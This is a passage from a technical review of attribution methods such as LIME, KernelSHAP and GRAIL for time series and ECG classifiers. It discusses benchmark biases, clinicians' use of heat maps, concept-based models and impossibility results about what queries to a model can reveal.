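Attributions can also fail because of how a network handles time and channels. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) reports that Ismail and colleagues found in 2020 that attribution methods often identified either the important times or the important channels well, but not both. They proposed scoring the time steps first and then the channels.

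Balestra and colleagues built a test in which the channel and time of the informative signal are known. They took five univariate datasets and placed each series in one of four channels, filling the other three with random noise. They also made each recording two thirds longer than the series, put the series at the beginning, middle or end, and filled the rest with noise. They trained an LSTM, a transformer and a TCN (a convolutional network for sequences) on all three placements.

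A consistent map should rank the points of the series in the same order wherever the series sits. Kendall's $\tau$ measures this. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Recall is the share of the highest-ranked cells that lie inside the series instead of in the noise. The series fills 15% of the cells, so a random map would have a recall of 0.15. The table shows the ranges for feature ablation across the five datasets.

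| Network | Kendall's $\tau$ between placements | Recall, series in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.00 to 0.71 |
| TCN | −0.03 to 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.96 |
| Transformer | −0.11 to 0.09 | 0.71 to 0.96 |

The LSTM's maps were the most consistent but the least accurate. On the power demand data, $\tau$ was 0.87 and recall was zero, so the ranking hardly changed between placements, but all the highest-ranked cells were noise. Balestra and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's reliance on the last time steps, where the maps put most of the importance. If the LSTM does depend on those steps, the maps may be faithful to a network that uses its input in an unexpected way. For the transformer, feature ablation found the series but ranked its points differently each time.

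Feature permutation, which replaces values with those of other series, had a recall of about 0.25 in nine of the ten dataset-model combinations that used the TCN or the transformer. A map that marked the right times equally in all four channels would have a recall of exactly 0.25, so the result fits the confusion of time and channel that Ismail and colleagues described.

In a second test, Balestra and colleagues swapped the informative channel with a noise channel and checked whether the attributions moved with it. For the TCN and the transformer, the attributions often did not move. But each comparison used two separately trained networks, and networks with the same accuracy can use different points, so some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference between the networks.

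Neither test included LIME or KernelSHAP, but both tests are still relevant because they covered feature ablation and feature permutation, which also work only by querying the model. The results differed more between networks than between these two methods, so an explainer's score on an LSTM is a poor guide to how well it would work on a transformer.

### Choosing channels

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) compared SHAP with dCAM, which extends class activation maps to several channels, on three synthetic and two real datasets. On data where the class depends on several channels together, SHAP applied to ROCKET worked better than dCAM applied to a version of ResNet, but took more computation. ROCKET is not a deep network and dCAM needs one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the explainer from that of the classifier.

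The paper also reports that a univariate classifier trained on the channels joined end to end worked as well as a multivariate one. Users can therefore apply explainers written for univariate series, as long as no segment crosses the border between two channels.

In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) judge attributions by whether they help train other models. They train Hydra, a fast classifier built on random filters, and explain some of its training predictions with Shapley value sampling or feature ablation. They then rank the channels or time points by the absolute value of the mean attribution, and again by the mean absolute value. A channel that raises the output in half the series and lowers it in the other half ranks low on the first list and high on the second. They keep only the channels or time points near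 the top of both lists, and train ConvTran, InceptionTime and a third classifier on the reduced data.

After the selection removed 80–90% of the data, models trained on the rest were comparable in accuracy to models trained on all of it. On synthetic univariate series, the method selected more than 90% of the relevant points, while existing selection methods selected at most 33%. Serramazza and colleagues also replaced the usual zeros with the average of the class means and report that this worked better.

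This is good evidence that such attributions, averaged over many series, find parts of the data that carry class information. It is weaker evidence that they explain a deep network, because the attributions describe Hydra. The deep networks learned from the selected data afterwards, and what a network trained on the full data used was not examined.

### Scores that reward a particular replacement

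Solís-Martín and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on their convolutional network for machine health, which predicts how long an aircraft engine will keep working. This is regression, not classification, but the results show how strongly the replacement can affect a score. They explained 256 samples and used eight measures, four of which appear below:

- **Identity:** whether identical inputs get identical explanations.
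- **Stability:** the rank correlation between how much samples differ and how much their explanations differ.
- **Selectivity:** the area under the error curve as the test removes the highest-ranked values first.
- **Acumen:** how far important values fall in the ranking after the test has altered them.

| Method and replacement | Identity | Stability | Selectivity | Acumen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
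| LIME, zeros | 1.000 | 0.554 | 0.835 | 0.753 |
| LIME, segment mean | 0.004 | 0.130 | 0.573 | 0.685 |
| LIME, normal noise | 0.008 | 0.131 | 0.582 | 0.677 |
| SHAP, zeros | 1.000 | 0.226 | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| SHAP, segment mean | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.582 | 0.505 |
| SHAP, normal noise | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.581 | 0.501 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.435 |

Zeros look far better than the other replacements, but the identity column gives reason to doubt this. Explanations that use a segment's mean almost never repeat exactly, even though the mean is as fixed as zero. Random replacement values therefore can't be the cause, and neither can random masks, since they would affect zeros too. The difference probably comes from how the software ran the experiments, which may also have lowered the stability scores.

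A different problem with the selectivity and acumen scores is that they may be biased towards explainers that insert zeros. If the test inserted zeros throughout, it favoured explainers that did the same. If it inserted each explainer's own replacement, zeros may have scored well simply because they disrupt the network more than a segment's mean does. A matching replacement makes acumen especially easy to satisfy, because replacing a zero with zero changes nothing, so the value's attribution must drop.

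Solís-Martín and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a convolutional layer, was the best method overall because it led on five of the eight measures. But they searched over layers and two weighting factors for Grad-CAM, while for LIME and SHAP they varied only the values that replaced masked parts of the input. When those values were zeros, LIME and SHAP both still beat Grad-CAM on selectivity and acumen.

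The way a series is altered also affects comparisons between LIME and SHAP on heartbeats. In *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models* (2024), Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa applied both methods to a recurrent network that separates normal from abnormal beats with 98% accuracy. They altered each series in nine ways, according to its attributions, and measured the loss of accuracy. They used DeepExplainer for SHAP, which relies on the network's internals, so the results don't carry over directly to KernelSHAP.

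SHAP did better than LIME in all nine settings for abnormal beats, but LIME did better in six of the nine for normal beats. Mozolewski and colleagues favour SHAP overall, relying mainly on the settings that separated the explainers most clearly. This criterion is risky because a test can produce a large gap between two methods for reasons unrelated to which one is right. The difference between classes fits the class-dependent effects that Baer and colleagues found in deletion tests.

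### GRAIL and twelve other methods on InceptionTime

The most recent head-to-head comparison is *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own method with twelve others and scores each under two kinds of replacement. GRAIL uses regions with established names as units. In a heartbeat, the units are the P wave, when the upper chambers of the heart activate; the QRS complex, when the lower chambers activate; the T wave, when the lower chambers recover; and the stretches between them.

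GRAIL describes each region by a few features, such as its level, trend, scale and peak. To remove a region, it draws new values for these features from a reference set, which by default contains series from the normal class. It then generates a curve with those values using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can produce random curves of a chosen smoothness. The curve must connect with the signal on either side, which avoids the jumps that a flat line or a stretch from another series often creates.

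The attributions are Owen values, which are Shapley values adapted to grouped units. They average only over orders that keep a region's features together, so the feature values add up to the region's Shapley value. GRAIL samples 128 such orders with three sets of random draws. It uses the same draws before and after restoring a feature so that differences in the generated noise don't affect the attribution. An extra unit in each region covers whatever the features don't describe, so the attributions account for the full difference in the network's raw class score.

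Each generated curve looks realistic next to its immediate neighbours, but GRAIL doesn't adapt it to the rest of the series, so a generated normal QRS complex can end up beside an abnormal T wave. Menadjiev and colleagues tried a conditional version and got exactly the same region values. That version conditions a region's missing features only on the region's other features, and when the whole region is missing, there are none. GRAIL's region values are therefore marginal Shapley values computed with more realistic curves, and the dispute over marginal values still applies to them.

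All methods explained InceptionTime classifiers on six families of data:

- **Synth:** noise with short planted patterns.
- **Mixed:** similar series with additional fixed inputs, such as a class code.
- **ECG:** single heartbeats from two public databases.
- **LUDB:** heartbeats from patients with and without an enlarged left ventricle, together with each patient's age and sex.
- **FordA and Wafer:** two industrial sensor datasets without labelled regions.

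The score is the rank correlation between the regions' attributions and the changes in output when each region is removed in turn. A score of 1 means the two rankings match, and a negative score means that regions with high attributions tended to matter less. In the table, the first number in each cell uses GRAIL's generated replacements and the second uses a conventional splice. The last column shows GRAIL's results when it has to find the regions itself.

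| Data (series) | KernelSHAP | LIMESegment | GRAIL | GRAIL, own regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth (30) | −0.227 / 0.491 | −0.290 / 0.541 | 0.872 / −0.184 | 0.774 / −0.086 |
| Mixed (30) | 0.149 / 0.385 | 0.576 / 0.363 | 0.921 / 0.219 | 0.850 / −0.051 |
| ECG (100) | 0.662 / 0.478 | 0.507 / 0.304 | 0.828 / 0.374 | 0.496 / 0.191 |
| LUDB (20) | 0.462 / 0.611 | 0.274 / 0.282 | 0.657 / 0.535 | 0.485 / 0.204 |
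| FordA (24) | 0.043 / 0.405 | 0.093 / 0.355 | 0.864 / 0.048 | 0.600 / −0.046 |
| Wafer (24) | 0.090 / 0.152 | 0.049 / 0.110 | 0.542 / −0.079 | 0.774 / 0.102 |

GRAIL scored higher than KernelSHAP on all six families with generated replacements, but lower on all six with conventional ones. The reversal is most extreme on Synth, where all twelve competitors scored below zero with generated replacements. Switching to conventional ones raised eleven of them to between 0.48 and 0.57 and lowered GRAIL to −0.18. Menadjiev and colleagues write that GRAIL still wins on real data with conventional replacements, the kind its competitors use, but their results don't support this. With those replacements, eight of the twelve competitors scored higher than GRAIL on the ECG beats, and all twelve did on FordA.

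The Gaussian process that generates the "on-manifold" replacements produces smooth curves, but the background in Synth is unsmoothed noise. The paper's measure of how far regenerated regions differ from real ones was 2.24 on Synth and 0.36 on the ECG beats. If a network was trained only on jagged background, its output may change sharply when it is given a smooth stretch, so the test may be measuring that change. GRAIL predicts the change well because it inserts the same curves. The "on-manifold" label therefore does not settle which column is more reliable.

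The reversal depends heavily on the choice of generator. In a separate test on Synth, GRAIL scored 0.66 with generated replacements and −0.09 with conventional ones. With a neural generator (a variational autoencoder), the scores were 0.61 and 0.34. With a diffusion model they were 0.43 and 0.44, although this version used far fewer samples. The Gaussian process is also miscalibrated, meaning that real values fall outside its predicted ranges at the wrong rate. Its calibration error was between 0.23 and 0.40, where 0 is perfect.

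The ECG result is the most informative for LIME and KernelSHAP because it has the largest sample and the best-fitting generator, and every method scored above zero under both kinds of replacement. KernelSHAP scored highest of the twelve competitors with generated replacements and third highest with conventional ones, behind the two versions of WindowSHAP. LIMESegment scored lower than both versions of TS-MULE under both kinds of replacement. On LUDB, KernelSHAP scored within 0.001 of the best competitor with generated replacements and highest of all methods with conventional ones. When all methods are scored on the same regions, the specialised variants offer little clear advantage over KernelSHAP.

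GRAIL's lead on ECG may be smaller than the table suggests. In another experiment in the paper, with 80 explanations, its default version scored 0.694 on ECG instead of 0.828, and 0.620 on Synth instead of 0.872. GRAIL also needs the cardiologists' regions. When it found its own regions, it scored 0.496, lower than ten of the twelve competitors. In overlap with the region cardiologists would expect to matter, GRAIL scored 0.587 and the best competitor scored 0.607.

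The score is limited for every Shapley method in the comparison because it removes one region at a time. In the two-bump example, removing any single unit has no effect, so the exact Shapley values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 could not score well. A correlation over roughly nine regions per heartbeat is also coarse, and five of the six families had 30 series or fewer.

Two of Menadjiev and colleagues' results on LUDB matter whichever method is best. They included age and sex as units alongside the signal, and age had the highest attribution for 62.5% of patients. Its average absolute attribution was 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex. A map of the signal alone would not have shown how much the network relied on age. They also repeated the analysis with three ECG leads. Lead V1 received 40% of the attribution and lead II 24%, which agrees with a standard clinical rule that uses V1 but not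 lead II.

GRAIL took 12 to 18 seconds per heartbeat in different runs, compared with 1.4 seconds for the basic version of WindowSHAP and half a second for LIMESegment. A network trained to imitate GRAIL's attributions took about 0.035 seconds and scored 0.776 on the ECG beats. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested whether cardiologists find either version useful.

### Which results recur

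The most consistent finding is that treating each single value as a unit works poorly when the input is large and the number of masks is fixed. This held for AlexNet, InceptionTime and the three architectures tested in InterpretTime. Shapley value sampling also tends to do better than KernelSHAP on single values, by a wide margin in InterpretTime and a smaller one on AlexNet, which again suggests that too few masks were used.

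Neither LIME nor KernelSHAP has consistently outperformed the other. SHAP did better in a 2019 comparison, but on AlexNet, LIME never needed more of the series than KernelSHAP to recover the predictions. In the GRAIL comparison, KernelSHAP beat LIMESegment on both heartbeat datasets. On the Mixed dataset, both versions of the LIME-based TS-MULE scored 0.595 with generated replacements, compared with 0.149 for KernelSHAP, but KernelSHAP was ahead with conventional replacements.

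Results also depend on the architecture. Feature ablation gave almost opposite results on an LSTM and a transformer, and in timeXplain's tests a different replacement worked best for ResNet than for most other classifiers. GRAIL, timeXplain and the comparison of eight segmentations each include only one deep network, and InterpretTime includes three but used single points rather than segments. None of these studies varies the architecture, the units and the replacement together, so it is unclear how well KernelSHAP with a few dozen segments works on recurrent networks and transformers.

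## Why the output is hard to read without domain knowledge

A faithful attribution shows which parts of a series the network responds to, but a deletion test cannot show whether a person can learn anything from it. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) makes this distinction for networks that analyze ECGs. It argues that the effect of heat maps on doctors' decisions remains largely unexplored, even where researchers have tested faithfulness thoroughly.

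Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) explain in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* why time series are harder to read than photographs. If a classifier labels a photograph "rooster" and the heat map highlights the comb, anyone who has seen a rooster can check whether that makes sense. Checking a highlighted stretch of signal often requires knowing what the signal means. Theissler and colleagues conclude that heat maps of time series are often promising for domain experts but ineffective for general users.

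Attributions are hard to read when the data are unfamiliar, and some images are just as hard to read as time series. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen et al., 2023) cites a skin cancer study in which neither Grad-CAM nor KernelSHAP gave clinically meaningful maps. Time series, however, are usually unfamiliar. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen et al., 2026) notes that readings from body-worn sensors are only indirectly related to activities such as walking. In one study it reviews, LIME linked walking downstairs to particular ranges of a sensor's angle. A reader would have to know how the sensor sat on the body to make sense of that.

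### What a reader has to add

Suppose a network takes one heartbeat from one ECG lead and outputs a probability of 0.9 for atrial fibrillation, a condition in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting together. KernelSHAP replaces stretches of the heartbeat with the matching stretches of an average of many normal beats, for which the output is 0.2. It then divides the difference of 0.7 among the three stretches of the heartbeat.

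| Stretch | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Nearly flat line before the tall spike | +0.5 |
| Tall spike | +0.3 |
| Broad bump after the spike | −0.1 |

The flat line has the highest attribution value. A cardiologist knows that a normal beat has a P wave there and that atrial fibrillation removes it. Readers who don't know this see only a coloured piece of flat line. They can't identify the missing wave from the time axis either, because its position depends on the heart rate and on where the software cut the beat out of the recording.

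The spike is the QRS complex, and its score of +0.3 doesn't show whether its height, width, slope or timing mattered, because inserting the average beat changes all of these at once. These properties have different medical meanings. A wide complex suggests a conduction disorder, while an unusually early or late one fits the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation.

*Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs*, by Neves, Folgado and colleagues, uses LIME to explain why a convolutional network mistook some supraventricular ectopic beats, extra beats that start above the lower chambers, for normal ones. The maps highlighted the QRS complex both in these beats and in the ectopic beats that the network had recognised. The visible difference was that the peak came slightly later in the misclassified beats. When Neves and colleagues shifted those beats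 in time, the network classified them correctly. LIME had located the evidence, but identifying timing as the relevant property took a comparison and a further experiment. An expert would still have to judge whether the network's use of timing reflected something medical, since such ectopic beats come early, or something about how the beats were cut from the recording.

A reader also needs to know what replaced the flat line. The flat line gets +0.5 only because its replacement, the average normal beat, has a P wave at that point.

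The last bump, the T wave, has an attribution of −0.1, which means that restoring it lowers the probability of atrial fibrillation by 0.1 on average. This does not show whether the T wave is healthy. If the only other class is "normal", the T wave's attribution for "normal" is exactly +0.1, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Neves and colleagues point out that with more classes, a negative value counts towards all the remaining classes together. A reader needs a separate map for each of those classes to see which of them gains.

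### How people have fared with the maps

Few studies have asked people to use these explanations. Theissler and colleagues found user studies in only a small minority of the papers they reviewed, and *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) reports that structured judgement by clinicians is still largely absent from research on ECGs and other time series.

The user study of LEFTIST is an early exception. According to Theissler and colleagues, its 194 participants found the explanations helpful, but people can find an explanation helpful without reading it correctly.

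The same caution applies to *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), where participants reported that LIME helped them understand individual predictions in 86 of 200 cases and SHAP in 82. Participants without an explanation said they understood only 7 of 200. Explanations made people feel better informed, but didn't help in more than half the cases. A pilot study in *LIMEtree* (2020) suggests that such reports can be a poor guide to performance. All participants found LIME's explanations of images easy or very easy to use, but they performed worse with them than with another type of explanation. Unfamiliar data were not the cause, since each image had just three segments, each containing one recognisable object such as a cat or a ball.

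A stricter test is forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output. In *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues combined it with ratings of preference and satisfaction to test explanations of transformers on 14 control room operators at two industrial sites. They conclude that the combination gives a fuller picture of an explanation's quality than a single measure.

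Neves and colleagues measured how heat maps affected diagnosis. A cardiologist, a recent medical graduate and a resident in geriatrics each classified 20 ECGs, first without a heat map and then with one. The maps came from the researchers' own model-agnostic method, which also uses the slope of the signal. In 60 readings, the three changed their answers five times. One change corrected an error, two turned a right answer into a wrong one, and two replaced one wrong answer with another. On a scale from 0 (detrimental) to 5 (very useful), the cardiologist rated the maps 1.6 on average, the resident 1.4 and the graduate 3.1.

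Three readers are too few to show that the maps do harm, and people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it. The graduate's comments are more informative than the counts. He objected that the maps highlighted shapes other than the clues ECG readers look for. For example, clinicians recognise a fusion beat by comparing the durations of certain parts of it with those of a normal beat, but the maps highlighted other parts.

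Doctors in two other studies raised similar objections to methods that, unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, use a network's internals. Theissler and colleagues describe a test in which two doctors saw no medical significance in the highlighted parts of ECGs because the highlights never covered an entire interval. On a second dataset, the same doctors judged about half the explanations correct.

Storås and colleagues showed two physicians Grad-CAM maps from a network that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG. The physicians expected the maps to highlight the same part of every QRS complex, since they read each complex separately. Most maps had no repeating pattern, and the physicians' confidence in the network fell. Storås and colleagues blame the explanation method, not the network. But the network was right for only 74% of test recordings, so some loss of confidence may have been justified.

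Broader surveys of clinical opinion are less critical. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a usability study in which ECG heat maps scored about 0.66 for usefulness on a scale from −3 to +3. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians find such maps "somewhat helpful", mostly as reassurance, and rarely change a patient's treatment because of them. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, 23 British clinicians valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate. A developer looking for errors may therefore need attributions more than a doctor does.

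Neves and colleagues distinguish between reasons to believe an answer is true and reasons why the system produced it. This distinction accounts for much of the disappointment with LIME and KernelSHAP. A doctor deciding on a diagnosis wants reasons to believe it, but the two methods can at best show why the network produced it.

### Experts can find a reason for almost any highlight

An expert's approval is weak evidence that a map is right, because a knowledgeable reader can often think of a reason for whatever it highlights. In *An explainable deep learning framework for biosensing data interpretation in biomedical engineering*, clinicians looked at plots of how a network's internal state changed over time and noticed that sharp changes often coincided with labelled events such as the onset of an arrhythmia. The paper treats this as a way to "retrospectively validate" the network's reasoning.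 But many things change when an arrhythmia starts or a patient becomes stressed, so a network that responded to the patient's movements could show sharp changes at the same times.

A mismatch with the textbook is as easy to explain away. When the graduate complained that the maps highlighted the wrong shapes, Neves and colleagues conjectured, to be provocative, that these shapes might be signs of disease that the human eye misses. That is possible, but no map could be judged wrong if a match with the textbook counted as confirmation and a mismatch counted as discovery.

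*Signal or noise?* (Bhardwaj and colleagues) reports that the maps of networks trained from different random starting points had average correlations of only 0.41 to 0.65, depending on the attribution method. A cardiologist might find a physiological reason for each of two such maps. The networks may use different evidence, but the cardiologist's reasons come from medical knowledge and would have been available whichever map was shown.

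The risk is greatest for conditions that doctors don't normally diagnose from an ECG, such as pulmonary hypertension, because there are no established ECG criteria to check a map against. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* argues that interpretability matters particularly for these conditions. The physicians in the study by Storås and colleagues had the same problem with a network that predicted patients' sex, which doctors cannot tell from an ECG. When Storås and colleagues analysed 919 maps, 93% of those for women were dark, which indicates low importance, compared with 60% of those for men. The physicians suggested that the network had learned a male pattern and labelled everything else female, but nobody tested this idea.

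Heat maps can still lead to discoveries. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* uses a variant of Grad-CAM to show that a network measured both amplitudes and intervals. It also gives an example of developing a new ECG feature from such maps. But a feature found this way should be tested on other data. For example, earlier work had identified the downward slope after the QRS peak as important for recognising a patient's sex, but Storås and colleagues, using the same heat map method, did not find it consistently highlighted.

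*Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that an appealing heat map can lead clinicians to accept a wrong classification. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring such effects by randomly assigning doctors to see the network's prediction with or without an explanation. Researchers would compare the two groups' accuracy, how well their confidence matched it, and how often they overruled the network's errors. A third group could see maps taken from other patients' ECGs. If those maps raised confidence as much as maps of the correct ECG, the doctors would be responding to the presence of a map rather than its content.

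### Models built on experts' concepts

In the ICML paper *Position*, De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining a finished network addresses the wrong problem. They distinguish *structural opacity*, when people cannot follow a model's computations, from *semantic opacity*, when people cannot express those computations in the terms they use to think about the subject. For example, a clinician may struggle to interpret "timestep 47" but understands "onset of tachycardia". On this view, attribution methods reduce structural opacity but leave readers to translate the result into familiar terms, which may not be possible.

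Their alternative is *semantic alignment*, which means designing the model so that its internal variables correspond to experts' concepts. In their example, an engineer monitoring a machine thinks in terms of overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear. The model should compute these quantities and predict failure from them. Formally, a model variable $U_t$ is aligned with a concept $C_t$ if the two are certain to be equal at every time $t$, given the series observed so far:

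$$P(U_t = C_t \mid x_{\leq t}) = 1$$

Trained networks can only approximate this. The relations between the concepts must also match what the expert knows, for instance that more thermal stress never reduces wear. Otherwise an engineer could read every concept without understanding how the model combined them.

The design extends concept-based models, which predict in two stages. With $c$ for the concepts and $Y$ for the class,

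$$P(Y, c \mid x) = P(Y \mid c)\,P(c \mid x)$$

One part of the network estimates the concepts from the series, and another predicts the class from the concepts alone. For atrial fibrillation, the concepts might be "P wave absent" and "irregular rhythm". A cardiologist who sees a P wave that the model missed can correct that concept and get a new prediction, which is not possible with a heat map.

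Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the classes. De Felice and colleagues suggest training on the sum of three penalties: one for wrong predictions, one for wrong concepts, and one for concepts that lose their meaning as the model projects them into the future. The third penalty matters mainly for forecasting. To classify a complete recording, a model could extract concepts from separate parts of it and combine them.

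Someone has to choose the concepts and label them, possibly at many points in every series. De Felice and colleagues consider expert labels the gold standard but point to cheaper options, such as having language models propose and annotate concepts, or labelling only some time steps. They also reject the objection that concept-based models are less accurate. Their evidence comes from such models for static data and from a language model, so it is still unclear how well the approach would work for time series classification.

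A more serious objection is that an explanation confined to known concepts can hide a shortcut. Suppose one hospital's ECGs begin with a calibration pulse, and that hospital treats most of the patients with atrial fibrillation. A network may learn to recognise the pulse. A segment-based KernelSHAP map could highlight the start of the recording, and a cardiologist would see at once that something was wrong. In a concept-based model with no concept for the pulse, the pulse might still raise the estimate of "irregular rhythm", and the explanation would then look medically sound.

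De Felice and colleagues recognise that forcing all information through the concepts can reduce accuracy if the concepts don't capture everything relevant to the task. A common remedy is to add a path that bypasses the concepts, but shortcuts can also pass through it. They describe controlling this leakage in time series models as an open problem. They also acknowledge that explaining finished models can help to find spurious correlations. Concept-based models and attributions therefore suit different purposes, and only attributions apply to a network that is already in use.

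### Named units, comparison series and sentences

Attributions are partly easier to interpret when their units have established names. GRAIL's ECG regions identify the wave, and C-SHAP's concepts, such as trend and scale, narrow down the property. Named regions would also have addressed the doctors' complaint about incomplete intervals. But many signals have few named parts, and a network may respond to a pattern that crosses the boundaries experts use.

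Comparison series address a different gap by showing what the signal was compared with. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the simplest version plots the replacement values over the original signal. In the atrial fibrillation example, the reader would see a P wave in the average beat where the patient's line is flat.

An explanation can also show a typical series from each class, called a prototype, or a series similar to the input that the network classifies differently, called a counterfactual. Theissler and colleagues consider counterfactuals intuitive, but note that most work on prototypes assumes without testing that people can understand them. *XAI for Time Series Classification* (2024) cites a study outside time series in which examples helped non-experts judge correctly, but people had significant difficulty with misclassified cases in an unfamiliar domain.

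Some researchers turn the evidence into sentences. TSXplain, which Theissler and colleagues describe, does this by combining the highlighted regions with statistics of the signal. Most of the experts and novices who tried it were satisfied, but the system is specific to one task. In *LLM rules for TSC* (2026), a language model receives prototypes for each class that a classifier predicts and writes rules in terms such as "sharp drop" or "slow recovery". These terms are easy to understand, but if the classes differ in several visible ways, the language model could describe a difference that the classifier ignores.

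*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how much attributions contribute to explanations of this kind. Three language models explained forecasts of a household's electricity use, given SHAP values, LIME values or no attributions. Two language models then scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Attributions supplied | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
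|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts was statistically significant, and it was small. The choice of language model to write the text had a much larger effect. The scores come from language models and cover only three test weeks, so they don't show what people would learn. Even so, a language model was able to write a plausible explanation from the forecast and the input values alone, so a reader cannot tell from the quality of the prose whether an explanation contains any information about how the forecasting model works.

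Explanations written from a fixed template are duller but safer. For the heartbeat above, one might read: "The stretch before the QRS complex is flat, whereas the average normal beat has a P wave there. Inserting that P wave lowers the probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.9 to 0.4." An expert has to name the waves, but the numbers come from the signal and from queries to the network, so anyone with access to both can check them.

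## What queries to a model cannot reveal

Queries can show that inserting a P wave lowers the network's output probability from 0.9 to 0.4, but no number of queries can show how the network computes those probabilities.

### Same outputs, same explanation

The argument has four steps.

1. A model-agnostic method learns nothing about a classifier except its outputs on the series that the method chooses.
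2. If two classifiers give the same output for every possible series, they give the same answers to every query. With the same units, masks and replacement, LIME or KernelSHAP then returns the same attributions for both.
3. Two classifiers can have the same outputs but compute them differently.
4. The attributions therefore cannot show which computation a classifier uses.

Take the series with bumps A and B, and suppose each place is either flat or has a bump. Network P has filters that detect a bump at A and at B, and it outputs 0.9 if either responds and 0.1 otherwise. Network Q has filters that detect flatness at A and at B, and it outputs 0.1 if both respond and 0.9 otherwise. The two networks give the same output for every series, so KernelSHAP gives both networks the attributions 0.4, 0.4 and 0. A deletion test cannot distinguish them either, because it also uses only queries.

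One reply is that for many purposes, only the outputs matter. De Felice and colleagues argue for models built on experts' concepts, yet they call a network's hidden states irrelevant to an engineer's operational decisions. Networks P and Q would make the same mistakes on the same patients, so a hospital would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

This reply is strongest when the user knows the whole input-output function, which nobody does for a real classifier. Even with only ten possible values per time point, there are $10^{150}$ series of GunPoint's length. Knowing the mechanism could help predict the output for untested series. The mechanism also matters to anyone who modifies the network. Deleting P's filter at A makes P miss series that have only bump A, while deleting Q's filter at A makes Q output 0.9 for everything.

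*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* notes that an explanation can pass output-based tests and still misrepresent a model's internal reasoning. It proposes that explanations should recover a graph of which inputs each forecast directly depends on. But this graph contains only inputs and forecasts, so two networks with identical outputs would have the same graph even if their internal reasoning differed.

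### Different behaviour, same attribution

Attributions can also fail to distinguish models whose outputs differ. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear. A *complete* method has local accuracy, so its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. If $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, a *linear* method gives each input the attribution it would have if its own $f_j$ were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, have both properties.

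The proof assumes that the input can vary within some range around its current value and that the background set includes values outside this range. It also assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are usually flexible enough.

Suppose the only unit is a bump of height 2, its replacement has height 0, and the classifier's output depends on the height. The bump's attribution is then the output at height 2 minus the output at height 0.

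| If the bump gets slightly taller, the output | Output at height 2 | Output at height 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| falls | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| rises | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| falls | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Neither attribution shows whether a taller bump would raise the output. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the current value and changes it further away to make the attribution equal any chosen number.

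For any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two such behaviours, the main theorem gives

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right across models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance across models with the other. Random guessing already achieves equality.

The least favourable models might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also average over randomly drawn models. They explain the input $x = 1$ for models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The background values average 0, and their $n$-th powers have an average $m$ between 0.5 and 1. The attribution is $a(1-m) - 1$ and the slope at $x=1$ is $na - 1$. Their signs differ whenever $a$ lies between $1/n$ and $1/(1-m)$, which happens more than a quarter of the time.

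They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict how the output responds to small changes in one input, specifically whether raising the input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all methods were close to guessing on the images.

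LIME is not complete and linear, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But its better results here do not carry over to time series segments, because Bilodeau and colleagues' version of LIME added small amounts of noise to the input values, whereas LIME with segments queries the model only with the original segment and its replacement. In the table, those queries would use heights of 2 and 0, which would give no information about a height of 2.1.

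The theorem does not make the attributions wrong. In the table, +0.5 is the correct value for how much the model's output would drop if the bump were replaced, but using it to answer a question about small changes is a mistake.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a similar impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs, which supports using segments rather than single time points.

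### Testing the question directly

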